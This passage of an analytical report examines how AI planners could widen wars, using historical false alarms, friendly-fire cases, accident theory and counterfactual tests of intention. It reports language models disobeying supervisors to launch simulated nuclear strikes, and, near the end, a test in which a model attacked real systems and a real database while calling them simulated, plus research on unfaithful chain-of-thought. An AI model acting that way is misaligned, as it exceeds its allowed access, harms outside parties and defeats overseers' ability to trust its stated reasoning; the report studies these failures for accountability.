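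One way to limit this is to keep the map in a separate system under different authority. The planner would submit a proposed set of strikes and receive an answer such as "acceptable" or "refer to a senior official", without the reasons. Somebody could still reconstruct parts of the map by submitting many slightly different plans, so the separate system would have to limit and log requests. The arrangement also would not reassure the enemy. If Chinese or Russian intelligence learned that the United States had built a detailed model of how their nuclear forces depended on particular bunkers and cables, they would have good reason to doubt that its only purpose was to avoid striking those bunkers and cables.

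## Escalation by malfunction, error or unauthorised action

Reviewing a war plan in advance does little to prevent accidental escalation, because the act that causes it is not in the plan. That act may look like an enemy attack. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US military first treated the loss as a likely Iranian missile strike. Two days later the military announced that another American aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake. If the United States had retaliated before then, it would have punished Iran for an American error.

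### Four routes to an unintended act

Equipment failure is the simplest route to accidental escalation. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs a case from declassified documents. The American warning centre tested its communication lines by constantly sending out a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero. A 47-cent chip began inserting the digit 2 into the message at random. Early on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, although no satellite or radar had detected a launch. The alarm lasted about half an hour. A second false alarm three days later led crews to start their engines again.

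Mistaken identification leads operators to aim a working weapon at the wrong target. Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that American Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

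An unauthorised action is taken intentionally but without permission. In September 1931 Japanese army officers seized the city of Mukden, and then the rest of Manchuria, without approval from Tokyo. The escalation was accidental only from the government's point of view. The language models that disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes did something similar.

Automated systems can also interact in ways that nobody planned. Two navies might each use software that keeps 10 per cent more drones over a strait than it counts on the other side. If one side starts with 10 drones and the systems take turns responding, with one move a minute, one side will have more than 100 drones in the air within 25 minutes. Neither system would have malfunctioned, and an engineer who tested either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

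### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow where staff checked satellite warnings of a missile attack. The new satellite system, Oko, reported a launch from the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Oko's designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep such light out, but near the autumn equinox, when the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up, that angle made the glare much worse.

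The satellite detected the light automatically, and a computer classified it as a series of launches. The warnings may also have gone to the General Staff automatically. Petrov had to judge whether they were real. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles and reported a false alarm.

Petrov knew the system better than most duty officers would have. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining Oko's programs, and adds that the system had entered service before it was fully ready. Ground-based radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, but it could not have confirmed an attack until some minutes later.

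Petrov could not launch anything, several higher headquarters would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet procedure probably required evidence of nuclear explosions before retaliation. The popular claim that he saved the world therefore goes too far. If Soviet leaders had believed the alarm and fired, the escalation would have been deliberate, though based on a false belief.

During the 1980 alarms, the American officers could also check the faulty display against direct satellite and radar data, but they still followed the checklist for an attack. A person in the loop helps only if they know enough to doubt the machine and have permission to act on that doubt.

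### How USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, an American carrier group in the Red Sea launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected. The cruiser *Gettysburg*, which directed the group's air defence, then fired at two F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier. The first jet's crew ejected and survived. The missile fired at the second jet passed one or two plane-lengths behind it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

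The ship had two main ways of recognising friendly aircraft, and both were unreliable. The Link 16 data network, through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which exchanges coded signals with an aircraft's transponder, had been failing on and off for weeks, and the sailors on duty didn't know it wasn't working.

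According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, the crew also thought that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

| Case | What machines did | What people did |
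|---|---|---|
| June 1980 | Sent and displayed false missile counts | Sent bomber crews to their aircraft, then stood them down |
| September 1983 | Detected the light and classified it as launches | Judged the alarm false |
| December 2024 | Tracked the jets, combined identity data and guided the missiles | Took the jets for cruise missiles and chose to fire |

Navy investigators held the *Gettysburg*'s commanding officer responsible and found that the decision to shoot was wrong, given all the information available. They also found that the ship had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists this lack of joint training among the causes. Blaming the captain alone would not fix the ship's equipment. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF flaw affected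 ships "across the board", and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that runs the ship's air defences.

### Perrow and Sagan on why safeguards fail together

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such events after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Accidents, Normal* describes two properties that make a system prone to them. The first is complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one step follows another so quickly that a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

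Three Mile Island had both. Four things failed there, including a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them by itself. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are inescapable in such a system, though rare. Far more often, a single part fails in a way that somebody could have prevented.

Perrow saw no easy remedy for systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. They need central control because there is no time to consult, but they also need local control because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of faults, and an organisation can hardly have both. Delegating to an AI planner would speed up the central response, but it would also take authority away from the person most likely to notice that the information on a screen makes no sense.

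A rival school, high reliability theory, holds that organisations can run dangerous systems safely if they train hard, learn from experience and put safety first at every level. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in 1993 against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces, and found that Perrow's fitted better. He added that organisations often fail to learn from accidents, because groups inside them have interests to protect and safety competes with other goals. On the *Gettysburg*, word of the equipment failures never properly reached senior officers.

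The *Gettysburg* case only partly fits Perrow's theory. In his ideal example nobody does anything seriously wrong, but the Navy found that people at several levels could have prevented the shooting. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, an engineering critique, calls the theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about what good design can do. The Navy's repairs partly support that criticism, although they came after an aircraft was lost.

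### Small error rates at scale

An error rate that sounds tiny can still produce errors every day. If each decision has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each decision independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The first day of American strikes on Iran in 2026 involved more than 1,000 targets.

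| Check on each decision | Errors that get through | Chance of at least one in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 1 in 10,000 | about 10% |
| Shares the system's blind spots and catches half | 1 in 2,000 | about 39% |

Most errors will not widen a war. Perrow makes a similar point about industrial accidents. By an American government count, 17 chemical releases in 20 years could have been as deadly as the Bhopal disaster, which killed thousands of people in India in 1984, but the other conditions for a catastrophe were missing. If only one targeting error in 100 crosses an enemy's threshold, the risk of crossing it is about 1 per cent over 1,000 unchecked decisions. Over the 13,000 targets of the 38-day campaign, the risk would be about 12 per cent.

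These rates are invented, and nobody has published a real one for an AI planner. The assumption that errors are independent matters as much as the rate. A system that gets everything wrong on one day in 1,000 makes as many errors on average as one that gets one decision in 1,000 wrong at random, but its errors all fall on the same day. An enemy could excuse one stray missile more easily than 40 on the same afternoon, because 40 would look as if someone had ordered them.

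### Why copies of one model fail together

Having a second AI check the first seems an easy way to catch errors. If each AI independently made an error in 1 of every 1,000 decisions, and any disagreement stopped the action, an error would get through about once in a million decisions. The chance of that happening over 1,000 decisions would be about 0.1 per cent.

A second copy of the same model is a poor check on the first because both have the same internal parameters, learned from the same data. An image or phrase that misleads one will usually mislead the other. Random variation in their answers may expose an occasional error, but it won't correct a false association that both learned in training or a wrong entry in a database that both consult. If the first copy makes an average of one mistake per 1,000 decisions and the second repeats 80 per cent of those mistakes, the chance of at least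 one uncaught error in 1,000 decisions is about 55 per cent, compared with 63 per cent without a check.

Engineers call this a common-mode failure. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan cites it as one reason that adding guards to nuclear sites can make them less secure. He also points out that people may take less care when they know somebody else is on watch. An officer who sees two models agree may likewise stop checking.

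After 1983, according to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently began using a second satellite in a different orbit, so that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections. A second satellite in the same position would have picked up the same glare. The equivalent for an AI planner would be a check that uses different evidence, such as a voice call to the aircraft.

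Even then, people may see what they expect. Perrow recounts how two American fighter pilots flew past a pair of friendly helicopters in clear weather to inspect them, and shot them down anyway.

### The argument that wars are not accidents

Many mishaps have not led to war. Lin-Greenberg (2024) argues in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Wars are not accidents* that "truly inadvertent wars are rare" because leaders decide how to respond to an incident and often look for a way out. President Kennedy, for instance, did not retaliate after a spy plane was shot down over Cuba in 1962. An Iranian-backed drone attack that killed three American soldiers in January 2024 did not start a war either.

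Pottinger and Turpin (2024) argue in *The Myth of Accidental Wars* that a mishap can be a pretext for war but not a cause. They follow the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who studied nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and found hardly any that deserved to be called accidental. An American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and a Chinese fighter hit an American spy plane in 2001. People died in both incidents, but war was never a serious possibility.

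The historical record supports those who doubt that a single malfunction would start a war. But Blainey's conclusion is partly a matter of definition. Somebody always has to decide to fight back, so a historian who looks for a decision will find one. That decision may still rest on a false account of an accident, and might not have arisen without the accident.

The argument also assumes that leaders have time to choose. In the F-16 case, the first explanation took two days to correct. A planner with standing authority to destroy any battery that shoots down an American aircraft would have acted on that explanation and fired at Iran. Leaders could still have stopped there, but it is harder to end an exchange that has already killed people on the other side than to decline to start one.

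Suppose leaders with time to investigate turn one serious incident in 100 into a wider fight. Over twenty incidents, the risk of at least one wider fight is about 18 per cent. If hurried leaders or automatic rules escalate one incident in ten, the risk over the same twenty incidents is about 88 per cent. The historical cases can't show which figure is closer to the truth for automated responses, because people chose the response in nearly all of them.

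### Locks, staged release, testing and automatic stops

Since the 1960s the United States has fitted nuclear weapons with coded locks, known as permissive action links, so that a crew cannot use one without a code from higher authority. The equivalent for an AI planner is a release key kept outside the software. Such locks work well against unauthorised use, but they do not stop an authorised person who is mistaken, like the captain of the *Gettysburg*.

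Locks can also conflict with what governments want from their weapons. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's statement that American commanders "have been asked to do the impossible", because their weapons must always be ready for use when ordered and must never go off otherwise. Each extra lock helps prevent unordered use but may also get in the way when use is ordered. A government practising Schelling's kind of brinkmanship may even want to leave some of the danger in place.

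Staged release gives a system authority a little at a time. The system might begin by making recommendations that nobody acts on, then control unarmed patrols, and take on more only after a good record at each stage. Oko, by contrast, entered service early.

Proving a low error rate takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a system errs less than once in 1,000 decisions, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. For one in 10,000, they need about 30,000. The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the system would be used, and Messmer points out that very little data from nuclear crises exists. After a major update to the model, testers have to start the count again.

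An automatic stop suspends a system's authority when a preset warning sign appears, such as a lost data link or a sudden jump in the number of targets. On the *Gettysburg*, the IFF failure could have triggered a rule requiring a voice check before anyone fired at an object near the carrier's landing path. A rule that shut down the ship's defences altogether would have been reckless, because real missiles were coming, and it would have given the Houthis a reason to jam the sensors. A stop also adds a component that can fail, as the safety device at Three Mile Island did.

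For systems that react to each other, a fixed cap may be better than a stop. If one navy in the earlier example limits itself to 20 drones, the other's software will settle at 22. One side can set a cap without the other's agreement, but it has to accept being slightly outnumbered.

### Agreements to report accidents and incidents

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. They also promised to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, and before test-launching missiles beyond their own territory towards the other country.

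The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with more ordinary dangers. It required warships to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks on the other side's ships and set up common signals. The US and Soviet navies also met every year to go over what had gone wrong, so officers could deal with a near-collision before it became a diplomatic crisis.

Pottinger and Turpin doubt the value of such channels with China, which has repeatedly suspended military talks and typically resumed them in return for American concessions. This record is a good reason not to rely on a phone call in a crisis, but a weaker argument against rules of the road, because a captain can follow those without calling anyone.

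States could extend both agreements to automated systems by promising to report any that fires, crosses a border or locks on to a target without authority. But a government can report only what it knows. Two days after the F-16 went down, the American military still had only a preliminary assessment. Messmer notes that it is hard to trace how a neural network reached a decision, and the network may not repeat that decision.

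### Why a true report may not be believed

Iran's military denied shooting down the F-16 and blamed another American jet, citing data from its air defences. The American military's preliminary finding supports Iran's account of who was responsible, but Iran would have denied it even if it had shot down the jet. i24NEWS's *US F-16 likely shot down by Iranian missile near Hormuz* (2026) also reports that a semi-official Iranian news agency claimed that Iranian air defences had downed the jet.

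By the same arithmetic that applies to warning reports, a government's claim that its strike was an accident is weak evidence. Suppose the government whose ship was hit thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the strike was an accident. Suppose also that the other side would call it an accident 95 per cent of the time if it was one, and 80 per cent of the time if it wasn't. Hearing the claim raises the probability only to about 73 per cent.

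A report of an accident is more persuasive if the responsible state also does something that a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to do, such as grounding the system for a week and handing over its raw sensor data. If a state would do this half the time after a real accident, but only 5 per cent of the time after a disguised attack, doing it raises the probability that the event was an accident from 70 to about 96 per cent.

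Blaming the software after an accident may make matters worse, because it is a convenient excuse that outsiders cannot check. A state could prepare by regularly publishing a digital fingerprint of its system's logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered them. If an accident happened, it could release the relevant log and show that it was unchanged. The fingerprint wouldn't prove that nobody had designed the system to misfire, and an enemy might learn from the log how the system identifies its targets.

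## How to tell which mechanism was at work

After a strike widens a war, investigators with a full log will be able to see what the planning system did and in what order. They may still not know why it did those things, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Investigators can find out by running the decision again, putting one thing right at a time, and noting when the escalation disappears:

1. Correct the execution. Assume that every order went out as given and every weapon worked. If no strike follows, the escalation was an accident.
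2. Correct the beliefs about the opponent, including what it wants and how it will behave. If the strike disappears now, misperception caused it.
3. Add the side effects that the planner left out, such as a target's second job in the enemy's nuclear command system. If that removes the strike, the escalation was inadvertent.

Investigators keep each correction in place while they make the next. If the planner still chooses the strike after all three, the strike was instrumental, because the planner would have chosen it anyway to achieve its objective.

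### The tests on a worked case

Under the earlier decision rule, a planner escalates when (p₁ − p₀) · V is greater than r · C. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.4 with restraint and 0.7 with a strike on a certain command centre. The aim is worth 100, and the strike carries a 5 per cent risk of a response that would mean a loss of 1,000. The expected gain of 30 is smaller than the expected loss of 50, so a planner with these numbers holds back.

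Four planners nevertheless hit the command centre. The first chose restraint, but a software fault turned its order to hold into an order to fire. The second mistook a routine exercise for preparations to attack, so it gave restraint only a 0.1 chance of success. The third had no information that the centre also passes orders to nuclear missiles, and put the risk of a response at 1 per cent. The fourth had all the facts right, but its objective assigned the aim a value of 200.

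| Planner | Its own sum | Execution corrected | Beliefs about the opponent corrected | Side effects added | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted order | 30 against 50 | No strike | No strike | No strike | Accident |
| p₀ = 0.1 | 60 against 50 | Strike | No strike (30 against 50) | No strike | Misperception |
| r = 0.01 | 30 against 10 | Strike | Strike | No strike (30 against 50) | Inadvertent escalation through entanglement |
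| V = 200 | 60 against 50 | Strike | Strike | Strike | Instrumental escalation |

The second planner's strike is still deliberate in the ordinary sense, because the planner knew that it might provoke a damaging response. The test also shows that the planner would not have struck if it had known the truth.

Investigators will never know the true values exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. The second planner would have held back at any p₀ above 0.2, and the third at any risk above 3 per cent. An estimate that restraint had between a 30 and a 50 per cent chance of working is therefore enough to settle the second case.

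The same wrong number can have different causes. The third planner might have put r at 0.01 because its files did not mention the nuclear missiles. Or it might have known about them but judged the enemy's leaders too timid to respond, which would be misperception. The calculation is 30 against 10 in both cases, so investigators have to look at the information the planner had.

### When there are two errors

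Suppose a planner makes both the second and third planners' mistakes, with p₀ at 0.1 and r at 0.01. It compares 60 for restraint with 10 for striking, and strikes. If investigators first correct its belief about restraint, the comparison becomes 30 against 10 and it still strikes. It stops only when they add the nuclear role, which makes the comparison 30 against 50, so under this procedure they attribute the strike to the missing side effect. If they add the nuclear role first, the comparison becomes 60 against 50 and the planner still strikes until they correct the belief, so they attribute the strike to the belief instead.

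Two smaller errors can also combine to cause a strike that neither would cause alone. With p₀ at 0.25 and r at 0.04, the planner compares 45 with 40 and strikes. Correcting p₀ alone changes the comparison to 30 against 40, and correcting r alone changes it to 45 against 50. Either correction stops the strike, so an analyst who tests them in a fixed order would attribute the strike only to whichever error was corrected first.

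Analysts can tell which mechanism was at work by trying each correction alone and in combination. Three corrections make eight combinations, counting the one with no corrections, and testing them all is very little work if the planner is software.

### Means and side effects

The fourth planner knew that it would damage the enemy's nuclear command, but that does not show whether it was *trying* to do so. If the damage was a side effect, the planner should accept another way of stopping the missile fire, such as striking a target with no nuclear role. Offering it that alternative will not help if the damage was the purpose.

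*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a mathematical account of the difference between intended and accidental actions. Its agent has beliefs about what causes what, with a probability for each, and a utility function that scores the results. The agent intended an action if it had at least one alternative and expected no alternative to turn out better. The first planner did not intend its strike, because by its own calculation the strike was worth 30 − 50 = −20 and holding back was worth 0. The other three planners intended their strikes.

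For outcomes, the rough idea is that an agent intends a result if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that result. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, express this as a guarantee. An agent intended to cause outcome O with action a if guaranteeing O under some other action, a′, would make a′ at least as good. In simplified symbols:

E[U given a] ≤ E[U given a′, with O guaranteed]

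U is the agent's utility, E is the expected value, and "guaranteed" means fixed at the value a would have produced. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. The car's destruction was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

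The fourth planner's strike was worth 60 − 50 = 10. If the enemy's conventional missiles were going to stop firing anyway, holding back would be worth 60, so the planner would not strike. Stopping those missiles was therefore intended. If the nuclear links were going to fail anyway, through some fault of their own, holding back would still be worth 0, so the planner would strike regardless. The damage to the links was therefore a foreseen side effect. If the planner's objective had instead rewarded disabling nuclear missiles, the damage to the links would have been intended and stopping the conventional missiles would have been the side effect.

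The same test distinguishes the two motives RAND gives for deliberate escalation. The planners of Rolling Thunder wanted Hanoi to notice each threshold as they crossed it, so crossing it was a means to their end. The fourth planner would have been content to stop the missiles without crossing any threshold.

The simple test can miss intended outcomes when an action has several reasons. Suppose a strike would bring two benefits worth 30 each and drawbacks worth -20, for a net value of 40. If one benefit were guaranteed without the strike, holding back would be worth only 30, so by the simple test the planner intended neither benefit. Both papers look instead for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative at least as good as the action. Here the set contains both benefits, because guaranteeing both would make holding back worth 60, more than the strike's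 40.

An agent also has to foresee a result to intend it. In an example both papers use, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him with the car. Likewise, the third planner cannot have intended to cut nuclear links it did not know existed, even if its objective would have rewarded it for cutting them.

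### Where the definitions run into trouble

The result can depend on how finely the investigator divides events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one person will stop it. If the model treats the collision and the death as separate events, the person who pulls the lever intended the collision but not the death, whereas treating them as one event makes the death intended too. An investigator who records "centre destroyed" as a single event, without separating the centre's conventional and nuclear functions, could similarly classify a side effect as an aim.

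Which results count as intended also depends on the alternative used for comparison. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was having no job, but only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative was a job that paid the same and pleased his parents. If bombing an air base would have helped the campaign just as much as striking the command centre, an investigator can compare the strike with that option, rather than with doing nothing, to see what else the planner intended.

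A more serious objection is that foreseen harm may deserve almost the same treatment as intended harm. Ward and colleagues capture only what lawyers call direct intent. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it does not want to kill the passengers, but a legal notion of indirect intent still covers the murders because the deaths were almost certain to follow. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a paper on the logic of intention, accepts that people do not intend every side effect they foresee, and leaves open which consequences an intention includes. A government that has just lost contact with its nuclear command is unlikely to care much whether the loss was intended or only foreseen. Investigators would do better to record separately what the planner sought, what it foresaw and accepted, and what it missed.

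The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed that an agent intends the effects without which it would consider its action a failure. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses this test for AI systems. The fourth planner would not have considered its strike a failure if the nuclear links had survived, so by this test it did not intend to destroy them. The test is easier to explain to a minister than a utility equation, but someone still has to establish what the planner counted as failure.

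### Rerunning the planner with the outcome already achieved

A language model has no utility function that investigators can read, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version of their test, in which an observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the system changes what it does. In one of their examples, a program was trained to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still headed for the far end, so collecting the coin had not been its reason for going there.

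An owner can do the same with a planner by telling it that the enemy's missiles have already stopped firing. If it still ranks the command centre first, stopping the missiles was at most part of the reason for the ranking.

The method can go wrong when the new information changes more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that gave instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. The mention of C-4 probably either made the model recognize what the text was or led it to weigh harmlessness more heavily, but a naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives.

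A planner could produce the same false result. Telling it that the enemy's nuclear links have already failed also reveals that the command centre has nuclear links. If it then drops the strike, the investigator might conclude that the strike was meant to cut those links, when the planner was responding to new information about the danger. The owner should first tell the planner only about the centre's nuclear role, see what it does, and then add that the links have failed.

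One rerun is rarely enough, because language models can answer differently each time. Suppose the planner strikes in 90 of 100 reruns with its original information and in 30 of 100 after a correction. The false belief then accounts for about two thirds of the strikes, and something else explains the rest. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a more systematic procedure for judging afterward whether an agent acted intentionally. The procedure generates scenarios similar to the real one, measures the evidence of intention in each, and adds more scenarios until the evidence is sufficient or their number reaches a limit.

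These methods suit a system that reliably adjusts its behaviour to serve a goal. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test gives the same result as the utility-based one if the agent always chooses the best action under every change to its environment, and departs from its alternative only when doing so is strictly better. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions. An erratic planner may change its answer because of a stray word, and someone using the test could mistake that change for evidence of a purpose.

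### The planner's intention and the government's

Suppose the government values the aim at 100, but whoever configured the planner entered 200. The planner forecasts the 5 per cent risk, accepts it, and sends the minister a one-line recommendation that does not mention the nuclear missiles. The minister approves.

Analysts then need to apply the tests twice, once to the planner and once to the government. The planner would make the same choice after every correction, so for the planner the escalation was instrumental. The minister, given all the facts, would have compared 30 with 50 and refused, so for the government it was inadvertent. These findings call for different repairs, because engineers need to change the planner's objective and officials need to change what the minister sees. For the state as a whole, the responsible leadership's intention should decide the classification, which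 makes this an inadvertent escalation.

The example is harder to classify if the minister also valued the aim at 200, because the minister would then have approved the act even after a full briefing, by 60 to 50. The act still counts as inadvertent, since the minister did not expect to cross a threshold. But by the counterfactual test, the missing information made no difference, so an opponent would have little reason to be reassured that the minister had not known.

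Escalation can also be deliberate when the planner's data shows nothing unusual about the target. This happens if the government knows of the target's nuclear role from files the planner cannot open, and approves the strike because of that role.

Whether the minister deserves blame is a separate question. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that blame should often depend on what a person ought to have believed. Their example is a doctor who honestly thinks a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read its warning. A minister who skips the annex on nuclear links is in much the same position, but one whose staff removed the annex is not.

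Each person's blame can also be small when many people share a decision. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame by how much more likely the person's action made the outcome, compared with the alternatives, and reduce it if the better alternative required a large sacrifice. If a lawyer's objection would have stopped the strike only one time in ten, because others would usually have overruled it, the lawyer's degree of blame is at most 0.1. Everyone in the approval chain could score that low, even though together they could easily have stopped the strike. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest judging the group as a single agent but leave open how to divide its blame among the members.

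### A pre-emptive strike on a false warning

Some escalations involve several mechanisms in sequence. Suppose a faulty sensor reports that the enemy is about to attack, and leaders believe it and order a preemptive strike. The second planner's numbers fit this case if the false warning lowered p₀ to 0.1.

Correcting how the crews carried out the strike would have changed nothing, because they did what their leaders ordered. Correcting the leaders' belief would have prevented the strike, so misperception caused it. But repairing the sensor would have prevented that belief. The episode therefore combined an accidental warning, the leaders' misperception of it, and a deliberate strike. Calling it all an accidental war would obscure the leaders' decision to strike, before which somebody could still have asked for a second source.

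It therefore helps to test each link in the chain separately. In December 2026, an American aircraft apparently shot down an American F-16 near Hormuz. That was the first link, and the initial belief that Iran was responsible was the second. The third would have been retaliation, but the United States had not retaliated by the time the military corrected its account.

Brinkmanship begins when leaders decide to risk a clash. If two patrols collide because leaders sent them dangerously close together, avoiding the collision would have prevented the clash, but so would keeping the patrols farther apart. Investigators who consider only the collision will blame the crews for a risk that their leaders chose.

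### What the opponent can see

A planner's owner has its inputs and can rerun it to investigate which mechanism was at work, but the opponent sees only a ruined command centre, which looks the same in all four cases.

Suppose the opponent's analysts think that seven in ten such strikes would come from a well-informed enemy acting deliberately, and one in ten from each of the other three causes. The damage alone gives them no reason to change those figures. They need evidence that differs by cause, such as whether another strike follows. If a side that meant to strike does so again within a day 80 per cent of the time, and a side whose order went wrong does so 10 per cent of the time, a day without another strike raises the probability of an accident from 10 to about 33 per cent. A well-informed attack is still seven times as likely as misperception, because a planner acting on a false belief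 is just as likely to strike again as a well-informed one.

In a RAND note on strategic warning, *Escalation Space and Assumptions about Enemy Motivations*, Jones (1980) argues that analysts in this position cannot avoid assumptions about how an enemy decides, and should therefore state them. The seven in ten is such an assumption. If it is written down, a colleague can at least challenge it, and the tendency Jervis described to see too much purpose in other governments is a reason to do so.

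The American nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie was more optimistic in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (1965). He thought it "entirely reasonable" to assume that leaders could usually tell an accidental outbreak of fighting from a deliberate attack. Once real hostilities began, he expected the enemy's intention to be "fairly obvious" from its preparations and, even more, from the scale of its attack. He therefore wanted the United States to plan a very different response to a conflict that began by accident than to a deliberate attack, and he lowered his estimate of the danger of uncontrolled escalation.

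The scale of an attack can help show whether it was deliberate. Petrov dismissed the Soviet false alarm of 1983 because five missiles were too few for a first strike. A large invasion that followed weeks of preparation is also very hard to mistake for an accident.

The F-16 case is less encouraging, because the American military took two days to correct its first explanation even with access to its own pilots and records. Brodie's "usually" may be right for leaders who can wait that long. It is much less useful to leaders who must respond within the hour, or who see no obvious build-up, only one limited strike that could be either a stray weapon or a deliberate probe.

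Brodie's memorandum also shows that well-informed observers can badly misjudge intentions. A British official told him that when Kennedy gave his speech on the Cuban missiles in October 1962, the entire Foreign Office expected the Russians to be in West Berlin the next day. Instead, Moscow became more cooperative over Berlin. Brodie concluded that observers should study their own errors before calling the Russians unpredictable. That is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that intentions will be obvious.

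Even where Brodie is right, his signs show only whether somebody ordered the attack. They cannot distinguish between the second, third and fourth planners, which all meant to strike and could have prepared in the same way. Scale is also a less reliable guide when a force relies on software, because a single shared error can set off many strikes at once.

### How far to trust the planner's stated reasons

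Reading a planner's explanation is much quicker than rerunning the planner. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and an owner can also question them afterwards. But the explanation may leave out what produced the decision.

One common experiment slips a hint into a question and checks whether a model that follows the hint says so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20 per cent of the time. By contrast, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task, but it also cites a finding that models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A planner's written fuel calculations may therefore be more trustworthy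 than its account of why crossing a threshold was acceptable, since it can pick a target without writing that account.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from cybersecurity tests that went wrong. In one, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's network. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then used a leaked password to enter a real company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

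In July 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, which in this report's terms is a finding of misperception. Anthropic withdrew the finding in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from the model's own statements. By then its researchers had run a close version of the second counterfactual test. They returned the model to the point where it was about to commit to its plan and edited the preceding evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real.

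| Measure, at the point of committing to the plan | Original evidence | Stronger evidence that the internet was real |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real | about 11% | about 88% |
| Reruns in which it went ahead | about 45% | about 45% |

The model's stated belief changed, but its behaviour did not. If the false belief had been driving the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them. In a further experiment, however, an added line stating flatly that the host was on the public internet always made the model abandon its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Its beliefs therefore had some effect, but only certainty made it abandon that route. Anthropic describes the problem as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness, which puts it between the second and fourth planners.

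Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time and out of context, classified 79 per cent of them as probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified them as such in about 1 per cent of cases. It could evidently recognise these signs, but once it had started on a plan, it dismissed them with other explanations.

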